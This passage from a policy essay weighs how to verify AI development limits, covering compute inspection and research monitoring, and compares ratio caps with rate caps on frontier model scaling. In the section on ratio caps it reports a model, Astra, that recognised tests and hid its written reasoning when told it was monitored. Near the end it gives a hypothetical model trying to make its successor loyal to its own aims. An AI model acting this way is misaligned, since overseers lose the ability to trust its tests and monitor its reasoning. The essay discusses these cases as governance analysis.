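Inspectors also need a common measure of capability. OpenAI proposes using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next word of a text, alongside other tests. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, considers perplexity hard to compare between companies. Perplexity also does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, and outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal code.

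#### Total compute

Compute is easier to inspect, although the amount of work depends on the rule. The simplest rule to check is a cap on how much computing power someone may own. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains that inspectors could ask for declarations and then check only that no large undeclared clusters exist. If the rule covers only AI development, inspectors must also separate development from other uses. To do this, cloud providers could classify the jobs they run, or some chips could be locked into small fixed groups that are impractical for training.

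A budget for several years requires a running total. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) warns that evasion may be hard to detect unless inspectors can link a developer's compute use over time and across separate clusters. Limits on the connections between chips would not solve this, because companies are getting better at training on scattered machines. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that developers might switch to training methods that use most of their compute to generate answers and only a little to update the model. Slower connections would not delay that kind of training much.

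A ceiling on training compute gets harder to enforce as algorithms improve, because smaller facilities then suffice for a dangerous run. *How to Catch a GPU* finds that inspectors could still control the facilities they know about, since they monitor each chip individually, but that detecting hidden ones becomes intractable as the facilities needed get smaller.

*The Closing Window* (2026) therefore keeps the approach in MIRI's draft treaty, which combines a compute threshold with restrictions on research that undermines it. Inspectors would have to watch researchers as well as count chips, so enforcement would lose some of its apparent simplicity over time. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 possible ways to monitor research, including search warrants and reviews of training code. Some are not ready for use, and Scher acknowledges that some might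 prove undesirable.

### The case for a ratio cap alone

A supporter of a ratio cap alone can argue that danger comes from unfamiliarity, and that elapsed time is a poor measure of familiarity. A 4x step after thorough tests may be safer than a 1.5x step after none, whatever the date. Nobody knows what yearly rate is safe, so a regulator who sets g has to guess. By contrast, a ratio cap lets developers proceed quickly when test results are reassuring and wait when they are not. Leicht similarly describes pacing as going faster when people are comfortable with security and resilience, and slower when they are not.

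A ratio cap also works well when a company pauses. If the company stops to fix a fault, it may still take only a 4x step when it returns, however long it was away, and it has no reason to train a model just to keep its allowance.

This argument depends on tests that people can trust. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) describes tests of Astra, an OpenAI model with strong hacking abilities. About half the time, Astra could tell that it was being tested, so its good behaviour was weak evidence of how it would act outside tests. When testers told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

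If each new model can also tell when it is being tested, a series of 4x steps could produce six reassuring reports from which people learn very little. A supporter of the cap could answer that developers should not take the next step until the tests work again. This is a good answer, and it is close to OpenAI's suggestion that the criteria for passing the first capability threshold should focus on whether people can still monitor the models. But then the requirement for working tests would be what slows development, and the 4x cap would only limit the size of each step once the developer was allowed to take it.

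### The case for a rate cap alone

Supporters of a rate cap argue that lawmaking and security work don't speed up when a company divides its progress into smaller models. Society may need "the option to buy time", as the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) put it. The rate cap is also one of the steadiest rules in the scenario. Its limit stays at 27 with a shorter cycle and faster algorithms, and rises only to 54 with a twofold measurement error. A uniform rate cap would also be hard to use against a company that the government dislikes, provided that officials measured every company in the same way. AI Futures Project makes a similar point about uniform limits on compute.

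Amodei makes a strategic argument for limits on speed. In AP's *The problem with slowing down AI*, he says that a country would give up relatively little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". DT Next's *Slowdown feasibility* gives the rest of his analogy with the missile treaties, which limited how much destruction was possible but preserved each side's deterrent. However, he is talking there about a limit on self-improvement. A rate cap would slow AI development as a whole, and he considers that kind of agreement the hardest to reach.

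The obvious objection is that a company could take a 27x step at the end of the third year. This would probably be rare, because a company that released nothing for three years would lose customers to rivals. It is most likely after a long pause for safety work, when the developer has had time to study its old model but has no experience with anything close to the new one.

A rate cap is also a poorly targeted response to a particular fault. AI Futures Project gives the example of a company that catches a model trying to make its successor loyal to the model's own aims. Slowing down would probably help, but the company should first withdraw the model until good safeguards are in place. A company growing at 2x a year could leave that model running and still be well within a 3x cap.
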